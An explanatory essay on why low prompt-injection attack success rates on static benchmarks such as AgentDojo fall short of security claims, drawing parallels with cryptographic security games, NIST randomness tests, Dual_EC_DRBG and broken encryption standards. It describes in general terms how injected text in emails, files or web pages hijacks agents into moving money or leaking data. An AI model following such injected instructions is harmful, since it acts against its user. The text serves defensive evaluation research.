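# What a Low Attack Success Rate on Static Benchmarks Does and Does Not Establish

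## What an attack success rate measures and what a cryptographic security claim states

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an AI system that reads it may carry out those instructions against its user's wishes. A successful attack on a chatbot produces a bad answer. Agents are language models connected to tools such as an email client or a bank's payment function, so a successful attack may also cause them to send emails or move money.

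Developers defend against prompt injection by training models to ignore injected instructions, adding filters and monitors, or designing the whole system so that an injection can do little. To show that a defense works, they usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. Many of these tests are static benchmarks, whose makers fixed the attacks before anyone chose or built the system under test. Cryptographers would not accept an ASR of 1% on such a benchmark as a security claim. Since the early 1980s, they have stated security as a limit on what any attacker with given resources can achieve, whereas an ASR, even when measured honestly, gives only the success rate of the attacks in the test.

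### How AgentDojo tests for prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any tool outputs as text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces prompt injection to this design, since the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, gives the same diagnosis in its 2025 post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI calls the attack "agent hijacking" and treats it as the latest form of an old computer security problem, in which a system mixes trusted instructions with untrusted data.

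AgentDojo is a set of four simulated workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has a list of user tasks, which are ordinary requests such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and a list of injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending the user's money to the attacker's account. The security cases are all the possible pairs of a user task and an injection task from the same workplace.

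| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a single test case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants a transfer to a different account. The benchmark places the attack text in data that the agent has to read to do its task. As the agent works through the request, its tool calls change the simulated bank's records. A fixed piece of code then checks the records for the attacker's transfer, and another checks whether the user's bill was paid. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

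They compute three rates from these checks. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted ASR, the figure developers quote, is the number of cases in which the attacker's goal was met divided by the number of cases run.

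### An average over a list

In the original experiments, the attacker reached the goal in 47.69% of cases against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and in 33.86% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cohere's Command-R+ had the lowest rate, at 0.95%, or six cases out of 629. But it completed only about a quarter of the user tasks when no one was attacking it, so its low ASR does not show that it was the safest choice. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even after an injection takes hold. A low ASR can reflect incompetence as well as resistance, so it should be reported with the utility figures.

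Success rates also vary widely around the average. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack workplace succeeded 92% of the time, while attacks with one travel goal, which required the agent to make an expensive booking and also email out personal information, never succeeded. The average also gives equal weight to attacks of very different severity. CAISI tested five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate across the five was 57%, which does not represent any one of them particularly well. It rose to 80% when CAISI gave each attack 25 attempts.

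The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which attacks are on the list. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four generic attack templates on the same model, with the same tasks and goals, and the ASR ranged from about 4% for the weakest template to roughly half of all cases for the strongest. Changing the benchmark can also change the ASR. Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, had an ASR of 1.9% on AgentDojo and more than four times that on the benchmark that *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced. Both measurements are correct, but they depend on the benchmark as well as the model.

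Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of a success probability that is defined only relative to a threat model. A threat model states what the attacker knows, wants and can do, and with what resources. Theirs consists of a criterion for success, a probability distribution over attacker goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If any of these is unspecified, the ASR has no definite quantity to estimate. They wrote about jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model, but the same reasoning applies to other attacks. Comparing ASRs measured under different conditions, they argue, is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another, and a larger sample does not make the comparison valid.

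*AgentDojo* describes its benchmark as a framework for others to extend with new attacks, and warns that for any specific attack, it is very easy to build a defense that stops that attack and little else. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that most published defenses were instead tested against the fixed, handwritten injections that came with the benchmark, so the resulting ASR measures robustness to a "frozen" attack. A defense can score well by detecting surface features of those texts.

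### The encryption game

In the preface to *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup (2016) write, "No amount of unit testing will uncover a security vulnerability in a cryptosystem." Taken literally, this is too strong, since tests do catch some programming mistakes. But the reasoning behind it is sound, because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test.

Cryptographers start instead from a security game, a precisely defined contest between an attacker and a system, with a rule for who wins. In the standard game for encryption, a challenger runs the encryption scheme exactly as specified, and the attacker may follow any strategy.

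1. The attacker picks two messages of equal length and submits both.
2. The challenger draws a secret key at random, flips a coin to choose one of the two messages, encrypts it and hands over the result.
3. The attacker guesses which message the challenger encrypted, and wins if the guess is right.

The messages must have equal length because practical encryption generally reveals how long a message is, and the definition allows that leak. Because the attacker chooses the messages, the designer does not have to predict which ones will matter in use. If an attacker cannot tell apart even the pair that best suits the attack, then an eavesdropper cannot tell "buy" from "sell" when both are padded to the same length.

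Someone who ignores the encrypted message and guesses blindly still wins half the time. The measure of success is therefore the attacker's advantage, the distance from blind guessing:

advantage = |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|

The attacker's advantage runs from 0 to 1/2. We take the absolute value because an attacker who guesses wrong 90% of the time has learned as much as one who guesses right 90% of the time, and only needs to reverse each guess.

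A cipher can withstand every attempt on a list and still be easy to break in the game. The substitution cipher used in newspaper puzzles replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a secret table. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible tables, so a tester who guessed a million of them at random would almost certainly miss the right one and could report an ASR of zero. In the game, an attacker submits one message that begins with a doubled letter and one that does not. The cipher always turns equal letters into equal letters, so the attacker can tell which message was encrypted by checking whether the first two characters of the encrypted text match. This attacker wins every time without recovering the table, for an advantage of 1/2, the largest possible.

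A security claim then states that every attacker with at most *t* time and *q* queries has advantage at most ε. A query is one request to the challenger. The simple game above allows only one, while fuller versions let the attacker ask for encryptions of many chosen messages under the same key before guessing. For example, Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running in parallel for ten years as the attacker's budget, and 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, as an advantage small enough to ignore. Textbooks often replace the numbers with "efficient" for the attacker and "negligible" for the advantage, which they define formally by how fast the attacker's running time grows and the advantage shrinks as keys get longer.

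The limit on the attacker's time is a compromise that allows ciphers to use short keys. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that a cipher can be perfectly secret against an attacker with unlimited computing power only if it has at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Sending a one-gigabyte video with perfect secrecy would require the two parties to share a one-gigabyte key beforehand.

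### How a proof can cover every attacker

Nobody can run every possible attacker through the game, so cryptographers use a reduction, a proof that any attacker who breaks a scheme could be used to solve a problem believed to be hard. The proof doesn't depend on how the attack works, so it also covers attacks that no one has invented.

A short example from Boneh and Shoup shows how a reduction works, using the guessing game itself as the hard problem. Suppose a machine takes an encrypted random message and recovers the original with probability *p*. If there are *N* possible messages, blind guessing would succeed with probability 1/*N*. The reduction uses this machine to build a player for the guessing game. The player picks two messages at random, submits them, receives the encryption of one, and passes that encryption to the machine. If the machine returns the first message, the player guesses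 "first". Otherwise, the player guesses "second".

Half the time the challenger encrypted the first message, and the player is right with probability *p*. In the other half the machine has seen nothing related to the first message, so its answer matches that message only by luck, with probability 1/*N*, and the player is right with probability 1 − 1/*N*. Averaging the two gives

Pr[correct guess] = 1/2 + (*p* − 1/*N*)/2

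and the player's advantage is half the machine's edge over blind guessing. A machine that recovered one message in ten, out of a vast number of possible messages, would yield a player with an advantage of about 0.05. The player takes hardly longer than the machine does. So if no attacker within the time limit has an advantage above ε in the guessing game, no machine with about the same time limit can recover messages with probability above 1/*N* + 2ε.

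Reductions can be chained, but the chain has to end at a problem whose difficulty has not been proved, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. The belief that this problem cannot be solved within given resources is the scheme's hardness assumption. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, write that before reductions were used, designers gave heuristic arguments for their algorithms, and an algorithm was considered secure until someone found a successful attack. With a reduction, some uncertainty remains, but it concerns an old problem that many people have tried to solve instead of a new scheme that few have examined. The security conclusion is only as reliable as the hardness assumption and the proof.

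The game also assumes, as benchmarks usually do not, that the attacker knows everything about the encryption scheme except the key. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883 in a study of military ciphers. Designs leak through captured equipment, former staff or patient observation, and an organization can replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked design. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to AI defenses. They argue that a defense should be tested against an attacker who knows the defense, designs the attack around it, and has a computing budget that the tester does not keep artificially low. Attacks written before the defense existed do not meet this standard, because they could not have been designed around it.

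### The two claims side by side

| | ASR on a static benchmark | Cryptographic security claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers covered | The attacks on the list | Every attacker within the limits *t* and *q* |
| Figure given | Average success | Ceiling on advantage |
| Attacker's knowledge of the design | Usually none, since the attacks came first | Everything except the key |
| Support | A run of the test | A proof that rests on a hardness assumption |
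| Counterexample | None is possible from outside the list | One attacker within the limits who exceeds ε |

The last row shows the practical difference. An attacker who defeats a defense every time, using a text that is not on the list, does not contradict a published ASR of 1%, which is still an accurate report of what the developer measured. A single attacker this reliable, working within the stated limits, would refute a cryptographic claim.

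The best attacker in a class does at least as well as the best attack on any list drawn from that class, which in turn does at least as well as the list's average. Apart from sampling error, then, an ASR is a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate, whereas a security claim requires an upper bound. Adding attacks to the list can raise the lower bound, but it doesn't establish an upper bound without a separate argument that the list contains the strongest attack in the class.

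The cryptographic form is still not easy to adapt to AI systems. The encryption game has an exact rule for winning, but "acted against its user's wishes" takes some work to define, and attempts to write games for AI systems, including one by Villa and colleagues, are recent.

### What zero successes in 629 trials would establish

Suppose an attacker fails against a defended agent in all 629 AgentDojo cases. The ASR is 0%, but the attacker's true probability of success may be higher. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give no successes at least 5% of the time solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering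 and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who are apt to take zero complications in a small series of operations as proof of safety.

For 629 trials, the 95% upper bound is 3/629, or about 0.48%. The bound is much higher for smaller runs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried one AgentDojo attack on two current models, with 20 banking cases each and no defense, and recorded no successes. For 20 independent trials, the exact bound is about 14%. The bound also depends slightly on the statistical method. For zero successes in 144 cases, the rule of three gives 2.08%, while *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives 2.60% because it uses a different type of interval, which is two-sided.

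Testing alone cannot establish a bound on the attack success rate close to cryptographic levels. A bound of one in a million would take three million trials without a successful attack. Debenedetti and colleagues put the cost of a full benchmark run on GPT-4o at about 35 dollars in 2024. At that price, three million trials would cost around 167,000 dollars, which a large company could pay. A bound of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would take nearly 4 × 10³⁰ trials.

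The more serious restriction is that *p* is only the probability that another case drawn in the same way as the 629 would succeed. An attacker instead looks for text that works and then uses it, and the 0.48% has no bearing on whether that search will succeed.

The figure is also too tight because the 629 trials are not independent. They pair 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, and a standard run uses the same attack template in every case. A model that refuses to forward a security code to a stranger will probably refuse in all 40 workspace cases with that goal, so the later refusals add little evidence. Attack success rates in the original results ranged from 92% in one workplace to zero for one travel goal, which suggests that outcomes are correlated. Stronger correlation would loosen the bound more. If all cases with the same attacker goal had the same outcome, the run would amount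 to 27 trials and the bound would be about 10.5%. The run also tests only one template, so it is a sample of one for estimating how a different template would fare, and the 95% upper bound after one failed attack is 95%.

The error margins in the original AgentDojo paper ignore this dependence. Its margin of ±3.90 points on GPT-4o's 47.69% is what the textbook formula gives for 629 independent trials. Several papers from late 2026 account for the dependence. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) computes its intervals by redrawing its 90 cases at random 10,000 times, keeping all variants of a case together, and measuring how much the rate varies. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that plant false memories in agents, also resamples whole cases, explaining that questions built from a shared scenario are not independent samples. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security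 Benchmarks* (2026) applies a similar correction to AgentDojo itself. It reports that renaming a tool the attack did not need raised the ASR by 0.88 points, with an interval from −1.00 to +2.76, so the change may well be noise.

Resampling does not help when every attack failed, however. Every resample also contains only failures, so the method returns an interval from zero to zero. The developer then has to use something like the rule of three, with an honest guess at how many independent trials the run contained.

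### What static tests are good for

A fixed list is useful mainly because it doesn't change. A developer who changes a model, a filter or a system prompt can rerun the same cases and see whether an attack that used to fail now succeeds. Software engineers call such a setback a regression, and catching one early is well worth the cost of the run. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a ready-made version that an evaluator can install with two Python packages.

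Static tests also make it easy to compare systems, provided that everything except the system under test stays the same. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the same four AgentDojo workplaces and judged success the same way for all of them. Large gaps found under matched conditions deserve attention. In an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, NIST, the US standards agency, found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading US models. A difference that large would be hard to attribute to sampling error, but it compares the models only on the attacks tested and might be different for other attacks.

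A low ASR also shows that a system blocks well-known attacks. This matters because anyone can copy a published attack, so a system that still falls for them is open to even the least skilled attackers. A static test can be decisive when the ASR is high, because showing that a defense fails requires no assumption about more skilled attackers.

A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful for testing defenses as models improve. Both models in the *aiAuthZ* experiment resisted the old AgentDojo attack without any defense, so a defense had nothing to improve. The attack success rate was also zero with the paper's proposed authorization gateway. The gateway's only visible effect on the headline figures was to lower the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

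## Random number generators that pass statistical tests and can still be predicted

Cryptography also has static benchmarks, and the best-known ones test random numbers. Encryption keys must be unpredictable, and computers need many of them. A pseudorandom number generator is a fixed algorithm that stretches a short random seed, taken from a physical source such as electrical noise, into a long stream of bits. Anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can reproduce the whole stream, so the seed must stay secret. The generator is then secure only if an attacker who has seen part of the stream cannot work out the rest.

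### What NIST's test suite measures

NIST first published its test suite for random number generators, SP 800-22, in 2000. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010) describes the current version, which has 15 tests. Each test computes a statistic from a string of bits and compares it with what fair coin flips would produce. The frequency test counts ones and zeros, and the runs test counts unbroken stretches of the same bit. Others measure periodic patterns or the length of the shortest linear rule that generates the string.

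Each test returns a P-value, the probability that a perfect generator would produce a string that looks less random by that measure than the one tested. A string passes if its P-value is at least some threshold, usually 0.01. In the frequency test, a string of a million bits passes at that threshold if the number of ones is within about 1,288 of 500,000. The string 010101... has as many ones as zeros, so it gets a P-value of 1, the maximum, but it fails the runs test because it changes at every bit.

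A perfect generator still fails each test about 1% of the time, so the tester has to run each test on many strings. With 1,000 strings, at least 98.06% should pass each test, and the P-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Rukhin and colleagues warn that there are infinitely many possible tests and no finite set is complete. The tester can set the probability of rejecting a good generator in advance, but the probability of accepting a bad one has no single value because a generator can be bad in infinitely many ways. Rukhin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "statistical testing cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis". Cryptanalysis here means expert attempts to break the particular design.

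### A toy generator

A very small generator shows why. Start at 0, multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Repeating this gives

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then 0 again. Each of the 16 values appears exactly once per cycle, so a frequency test detects nothing wrong. In binary, the cycle has 32 ones and 32 zeros.

A blind guess at the next value is correct with probability 1/16, but someone who knows the rule and sees one value can predict the next with certainty, an advantage of 15/16.

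Other tests would catch this generator, since its values alternate between even and odd. But a designer who knew about such a test could remove the alternation by dropping the last bit of each value. The generator would be no safer, because anyone who knew the rule could then predict all the other outputs from two consecutive ones.

The most reliable test uses the generator's own rule and checks whether each value equals five times the previous one plus three, modulo 16. Sixteen truly random values would follow that rule about once in 10¹⁸ tries. But nobody would put this test in a general-purpose suite before seeing the generator. The test corresponds to an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs for a particular defense.

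### Saarinen's critique and NIST's decision

SP 800-22 itself describes larger generators with the same problem. Its appendix contains nine "reference generators". *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (Saarinen, 2022) examines each one and concludes that none is secure, yet many pass the tests.

One of the nine generators squares a 512-bit number, takes the remainder modulo a prime, and outputs the full result. Anyone who sees one output can repeat the calculation to get the next. Another cubes a 512-bit number, and the last byte of its output repeats every 16 blocks. Saarinen says the suite does not detect this repetition. A third resembles the toy generator but is larger, though its internal state is still only 31 bits, or about two billion possible values.

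Saarinen gives no test-by-test scores, and some of the nine generators are weaker than others. Two of them, Blum-Blum-Shub and Micali-Schnorr, rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Saarinen objects that a quantum computer could break these two and that whoever chose their parameters might keep a secret key.

The paper also makes a more general argument, which applies even to strong algorithms. The output of a standard cipher or hash function passes the tests even when there is no secret seed and anyone can compute it. The tests can also reject good sources, because physical noise is often uneven and would fail even when nobody can predict it. Saarinen recommends modeling how the physical source behaves and backing the generator with a reduction to a well-studied algorithm such as the AES cipher.

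NIST started reviewing the document in August 2021. In January 2022 it proposed a revision that would, among other changes, clarify how to use the tests. That April, after further comments, NIST decided that the revised document should reject the suite's "use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". According to Saarinen, NIST's own validation program had already stopped using it.

The revision was still pending in 2026. At the end of May, NIST listed the 2010 version by Rukhin and colleagues as current, with a note that the agency would revise it. NIST's *News & Updates* page lists no draft from late July to early November. *Testing the Tests* (Riesinger and Fuß, 2025) found imprecise constants and incorrect worked examples in the document, and problems in its reference code.

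People still use the suite, which *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), a review, calls the most used test of its kind. *A chaotic flux cipher based on the random cubic family* (2026) tests a new cipher's key stream for randomness and reports that one string of 6,480 bits passed, although SP 800-22 recommends testing about 100 strings or more at a threshold of 0.01. One of the reported passes is for the random excursions test, which treats the bits as steps up and down and requires at least 500 returns to the starting point. A truly random string of 6,480 bits would return only about 64 times on average, so this pass is very weak evidence even of statistical randomness.

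*Random Number Generation from Pulsars* (2025) reports that its generator passed every test, but presents this only as complementary evidence because insecure generators can pass too.

### The next-bit test and Yao's theorem

In 1982, Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of a secure generator that requires unpredictable output and does not depend on a list of tests. In the next-bit test, an algorithm sees the first *i* bits of the output and guesses the next one. A generator is secure under this definition if no efficient algorithm can guess correctly, at any position, with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

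Andrew Yao's definition of a secure generator covers every efficient test anyone could devise, including all 15 of NIST's. A challenger flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker the generator's output, made from a secret random seed, or the same number of truly random bits. The attacker then guesses which it was. The generator is secure if no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage over random guessing.

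Yao's definition requires a generator to pass every efficient test. Yao proved that passing every efficient next-bit test is enough, by showing how to turn any efficient test that distinguishes the generator's output from random bits into an efficient next-bit predictor.

1. Suppose a test answers "generated" more often for the generator's output than for random bits, and call the difference in probability δ. The strings are *n* bits long.
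2. Consider mixed strings whose first *i* bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are random. As *i* goes from 0 to *n*, the strings change from fully random to fully generated, and the probability of the answer "generated" rises by δ in total.
3. There are *n* steps, so at least one of them must raise the probability by δ/*n* or more. The strings before and after that step differ only in whether one particular bit came from the generator.
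4. To predict that bit, take the generated bits before it, add a random guess for the bit itself, and fill the rest of the string with random bits. Run the test. If the answer is "generated", keep the guess, and otherwise reverse it.

Working through the probabilities gives

Pr[correct prediction] ≥ 1/2 + δ/*n*

If a test has a difference of 0.1 on strings of 1,000 bits, the predictor is right at least 50.01% of the time. This edge is small but far larger than a limit such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If no efficient predictor has a noticeable edge, no efficient test can have a noticeable difference.

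The theorem leaves the designer with only one kind of attack to rule out, but the designer must rule out every efficient version of it. A finite suite of tests cannot do this. A generator that passes 15 tests may fail a sixteenth, and an attacker who knows the design can write the sixteenth specifically for that generator. A proof can rule out all the efficient versions at once, but it relies on the assumption that some problem is hard to solve. Blum and Micali, for example, showed that predicting their generator would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which mathematicians believe is hard.

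### Dual_EC_DRBG

A generator can also be predictable to only one party. NIST standardized Dual_EC_DRBG in June 2006 as one of four recommended generators. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is believed to be hard. The standard did not explain where P and Q came from.

In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson presented *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference. They pointed out that a number links the generator's two points, P and Q, and that anyone who knows it can use a short stretch of output to work out the generator's internal state and predict everything that follows. They could not calculate the number for NIST's points, so they replaced Q with a point for which they knew it. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough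 to identify the state. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door, and said they did not know whether the designer had the number.

Dual_EC_DRBG also had an ordinary statistical flaw. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts that outside cryptographers reported biases in its output in March and May 2006, before NIST adopted it. *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007) describes the bias as small and not serious enough to make the algorithm unusable. Testing the output could reveal this bias but not whether someone held the secret number.

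NIST kept the generator. In a letter to Schneier, it wrote that it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers. The absence of a known attacker was weak evidence that nobody had them, because anyone who did would have had good reason to keep quiet.

In September 2013, The New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had engineered the weakness. By then, dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual_EC_DRBG, and it was the default in one sold by RSA Security. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default.

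Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers then tested how practical the attack was against the encryption that protects web connections. They put points with a known linking number into four software libraries. Recovering the internal state on a cluster of 16 processors took at most about two seconds for one version of RSA's library and about 64 minutes for another. NIST advised against using the generator in September 2013, removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014, and finalized the removal in June 2015.

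The cryptographic definition would have excluded this design from the start. For any fixed pair of points, an efficient algorithm with the number linking them written into it can predict the output. The generator fails the definition because such an algorithm exists, even if no tester knows the number. A test suite can include only the algorithms that its makers know how to write.

### How far the parallel with prompt injection goes

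A fixed list of prompt injections has the same weakness as a fixed list of statistical tests, since neither includes attacks designed around the system being tested. Tuning a defense until it passes is much like dropping the last bit of the toy generator's output. SP 800-22 and AgentDojo both warn about these limits, but others still presented good scores as evidence of security.

But AI defenses usually lack the exact definition of success that random number generators have. A prediction of the next bit is right or wrong, whereas sending a file to a stranger may be theft in one conversation and what the user asked for in another.

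Yao's theorem, which depends on this exactness, shows that resistance to one kind of attack, prediction, implies resistance to all efficient tests. Prompt injection has no comparable theorem that would let a developer study one narrow class of attacks and draw a conclusion about the rest.

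## Two encryption standards that were broken: an attacker left out, and an error in a proof

The encryption game in the first section lets an attacker ask for encryptions but never for decryptions, which describes an eavesdropper well enough. Attackers on the internet can also send their own messages and watch how the other side reacts, and in 1998 a widely used encryption standard turned out to be unsafe against them. The proof for a later standard, OCB2, covered attackers who send messages, but it contained an error that went unnoticed for 14 years.

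### PKCS#1 v1.5 and the server's error messages

RSA is a public-key scheme in which anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Plain RSA always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper could encrypt likely messages and compare the results with what was sent. Software therefore adds random bytes, called padding, before encrypting. PKCS#1 v1.5, which the company RSA published in 1993, fixed the layout of the padded message. SSL 3.0, the forerunner of the TLS protocol that now protects web connections, used this format to send the secret from which a browser and a server derived their shared keys.

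After decrypting a message, a server checked its format and returned an error if the format was wrong. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker could use these errors to decrypt a recorded message. The attacker sends the server many altered ciphertexts and notes which ones it accepts as correctly formatted. Each reply reveals only one bit, but the attacker can use all the earlier replies to choose the next ciphertext, gradually narrowing the possibilities for the original message to one.

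Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would take about a million (2²⁰) queries for a 1024-bit key. In experiments against a simulated server, with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and two million. The attack does not find the private key or factor anything, so it gave no reason to doubt that RSA is hard to break.

Hal Finney, a cryptographer, checked three SSL servers for the paper. One verified only the padding format. Another made further checks but returned different errors for different failures, which still allowed the attack. The third leaked nothing through its errors. Bleichenbacher added that even if the error messages were identical, an attacker could still tell well-formatted messages from badly formatted ones by timing the replies if the server took longer to reject the well-formatted ones.

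### Chosen-ciphertext security

Cryptographers already had a game that covered this attacker, published by Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon in 1991. It adds a decryption service to the guessing game. At any point, the attacker may submit ciphertexts and receive either their decryptions or a notice that they are invalid. The attacker may not submit the challenge, the ciphertext whose contents it has to guess, because the decryption would reveal the answer. A scheme is chosen-ciphertext secure if no attacker within the stated limits has more than a tiny advantage.

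Security in this game is much harder to achieve than security against an eavesdropper. Some ciphers combine the message, bit by bit, with the output of a secure random number generator, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. An eavesdropper learns nothing from the ciphertext. In the stronger game, the attacker flips the last bit of the challenge, submits the altered ciphertext for decryption, and gets back the original message with its last bit flipped. The attacker therefore wins every time, which is an advantage of 1/2.

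The stronger game gives the attacker whole decryptions, so it also covers an attacker who learns only one bit about each decryption. It therefore covered attacks that use SSL's error messages, without anyone having to foresee those messages. Many people had regarded the game as a theoretical matter because no sensible server decrypts messages for strangers. Bleichenbacher remarks on this attitude, and so does *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*, a later paper on the same standard.

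PKCS#1 v1.5 had no security proof in either game. Even a correct proof against eavesdroppers would not have helped here, because it would have applied to a different attacker. A static benchmark of prompt injections leaves out the same kind of feedback. Each text is submitted once, and nobody uses the agent's reply to write a better one.

### ROBOT

Version 2.0 of the standard introduced a different padding, OAEP, with a proof of chosen-ciphertext security. The designers of TLS kept the old padding for compatibility with existing software, and told programmers to make servers respond identically whether or not the format was correct.

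Many servers were still vulnerable in 2017. In *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, research made public that December, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018) carried out the first large-scale search for the flaw and found it on almost a third of the 100 most popular websites. TechTarget's *Why the Bleichenbacher attack is still around* reports that the affected hosts included Facebook and PayPal, and that eight major vendors and open source projects had vulnerable products. Minor variations on the 1998 attack still worked. As a demonstration, Böck and colleagues produced a signature that should have required facebook.com's private key, without having the key.

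"Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat" recommended abandoning both the padding and TLS's RSA key exchange instead of patching servers again. The existing countermeasure had to be implemented correctly in every product, and after 19 years it had not removed the flaw. TLS 1.3, released in August 2018, dropped the RSA key exchange.

### OCB2 and its proof

Authenticated encryption hides a message and also lets the receiver detect any change to it. If the receiver rejects all altered ciphertexts, an attacker learns nothing by submitting them. Phillip Rogaway presented OCB2 in 2004. It provides authenticated encryption for long messages using a block cipher such as AES, which on its own handles only 16 bytes at a time. OCB2 was unusually fast and entered an ISO standard in 2009.

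In the game for forgery, the attacker may ask for encryptions of chosen messages and wins by producing a new ciphertext that the receiver accepts. The theorem for OCB2 said that, if the block cipher is sound, the attacker's chance of success is at most on the order of

σ² / 2¹²⁸

where σ is the number of 16-byte blocks processed. This leaves out a small constant factor and the chance of guessing the short tag that authenticates each message. After 17 terabytes of data, or 2⁴⁰ blocks, the expression is 2⁻⁴⁸, about one in 280 trillion.

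*Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) presented an attack that produces a forgery after a single encryption request, for a message whose contents are almost entirely known. The attack succeeds every time, and Inoue and Minematsu confirmed it on OCB2's reference code. The theorem had put the probability of a forgery below one in 10³⁰ for a message of a few blocks. Bertram Poettering soon found a way to distinguish OCB2's ciphertexts from random ones, and by mid-November *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) had extended the attacks to recovering messages.

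OCB2 uses a component, XEX*, that turns one block cipher into a family of ciphers, with a different member for each position in the message. A designer can use a member in a way that takes less computation but is safe only if attackers never see it decrypt, or in a way that takes more computation and stays safe even if they do. The theorem about XEX* requires that no member be used in both ways. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) found in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that OCB2 sometimes uses the same member in both. The block cipher was not at fault and the theorem was correct, but the proof for OCB2 applied the theorem where its conditions did not hold.

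The attacks do not work on OCB1 or OCB3, the other versions of the design. Bernstein (2018), who called the OCB2 story "terrifying", noted that Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years. In January 2019, the ISO committee responsible for the standard published a warning about OCB2. The standard's 2020 edition removed OCB2 and kept the other five schemes. Inoue and colleagues also proposed small repairs to OCB2, with new proofs.

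### What a reduction leaves open

A correct reduction shows that a scheme is secure if an older problem is hard, but only within a particular security game. That game may leave out something an attacker can do. For example, a game in which the attacker only eavesdrops leaves out the error messages that Bleichenbacher's attack used.

The software may also differ from the scheme in the proof. OAEP replaced the broken padding, but in 2001 James Manger showed that if a server revealed which step of OAEP decryption had failed, an attacker could decrypt a message with about a thousand queries. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker receives either a decryption or a notice that the ciphertext is invalid, but not the reason it is invalid, so the game's guarantee did not cover such a server.

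A reduction can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the best algorithm for the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the reduction turns an attacker who runs for *t* steps into a solver that runs for 2⁴⁰ × *t* steps. The theorem then rules out only attackers who need fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, which a laptop can do in under an hour. Designers can compensate with longer keys, but this makes the scheme slower. A proof in terms of "efficient" attackers and "negligible" advantages also does not show how much longer the keys should be.

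### The dispute over "provable security"

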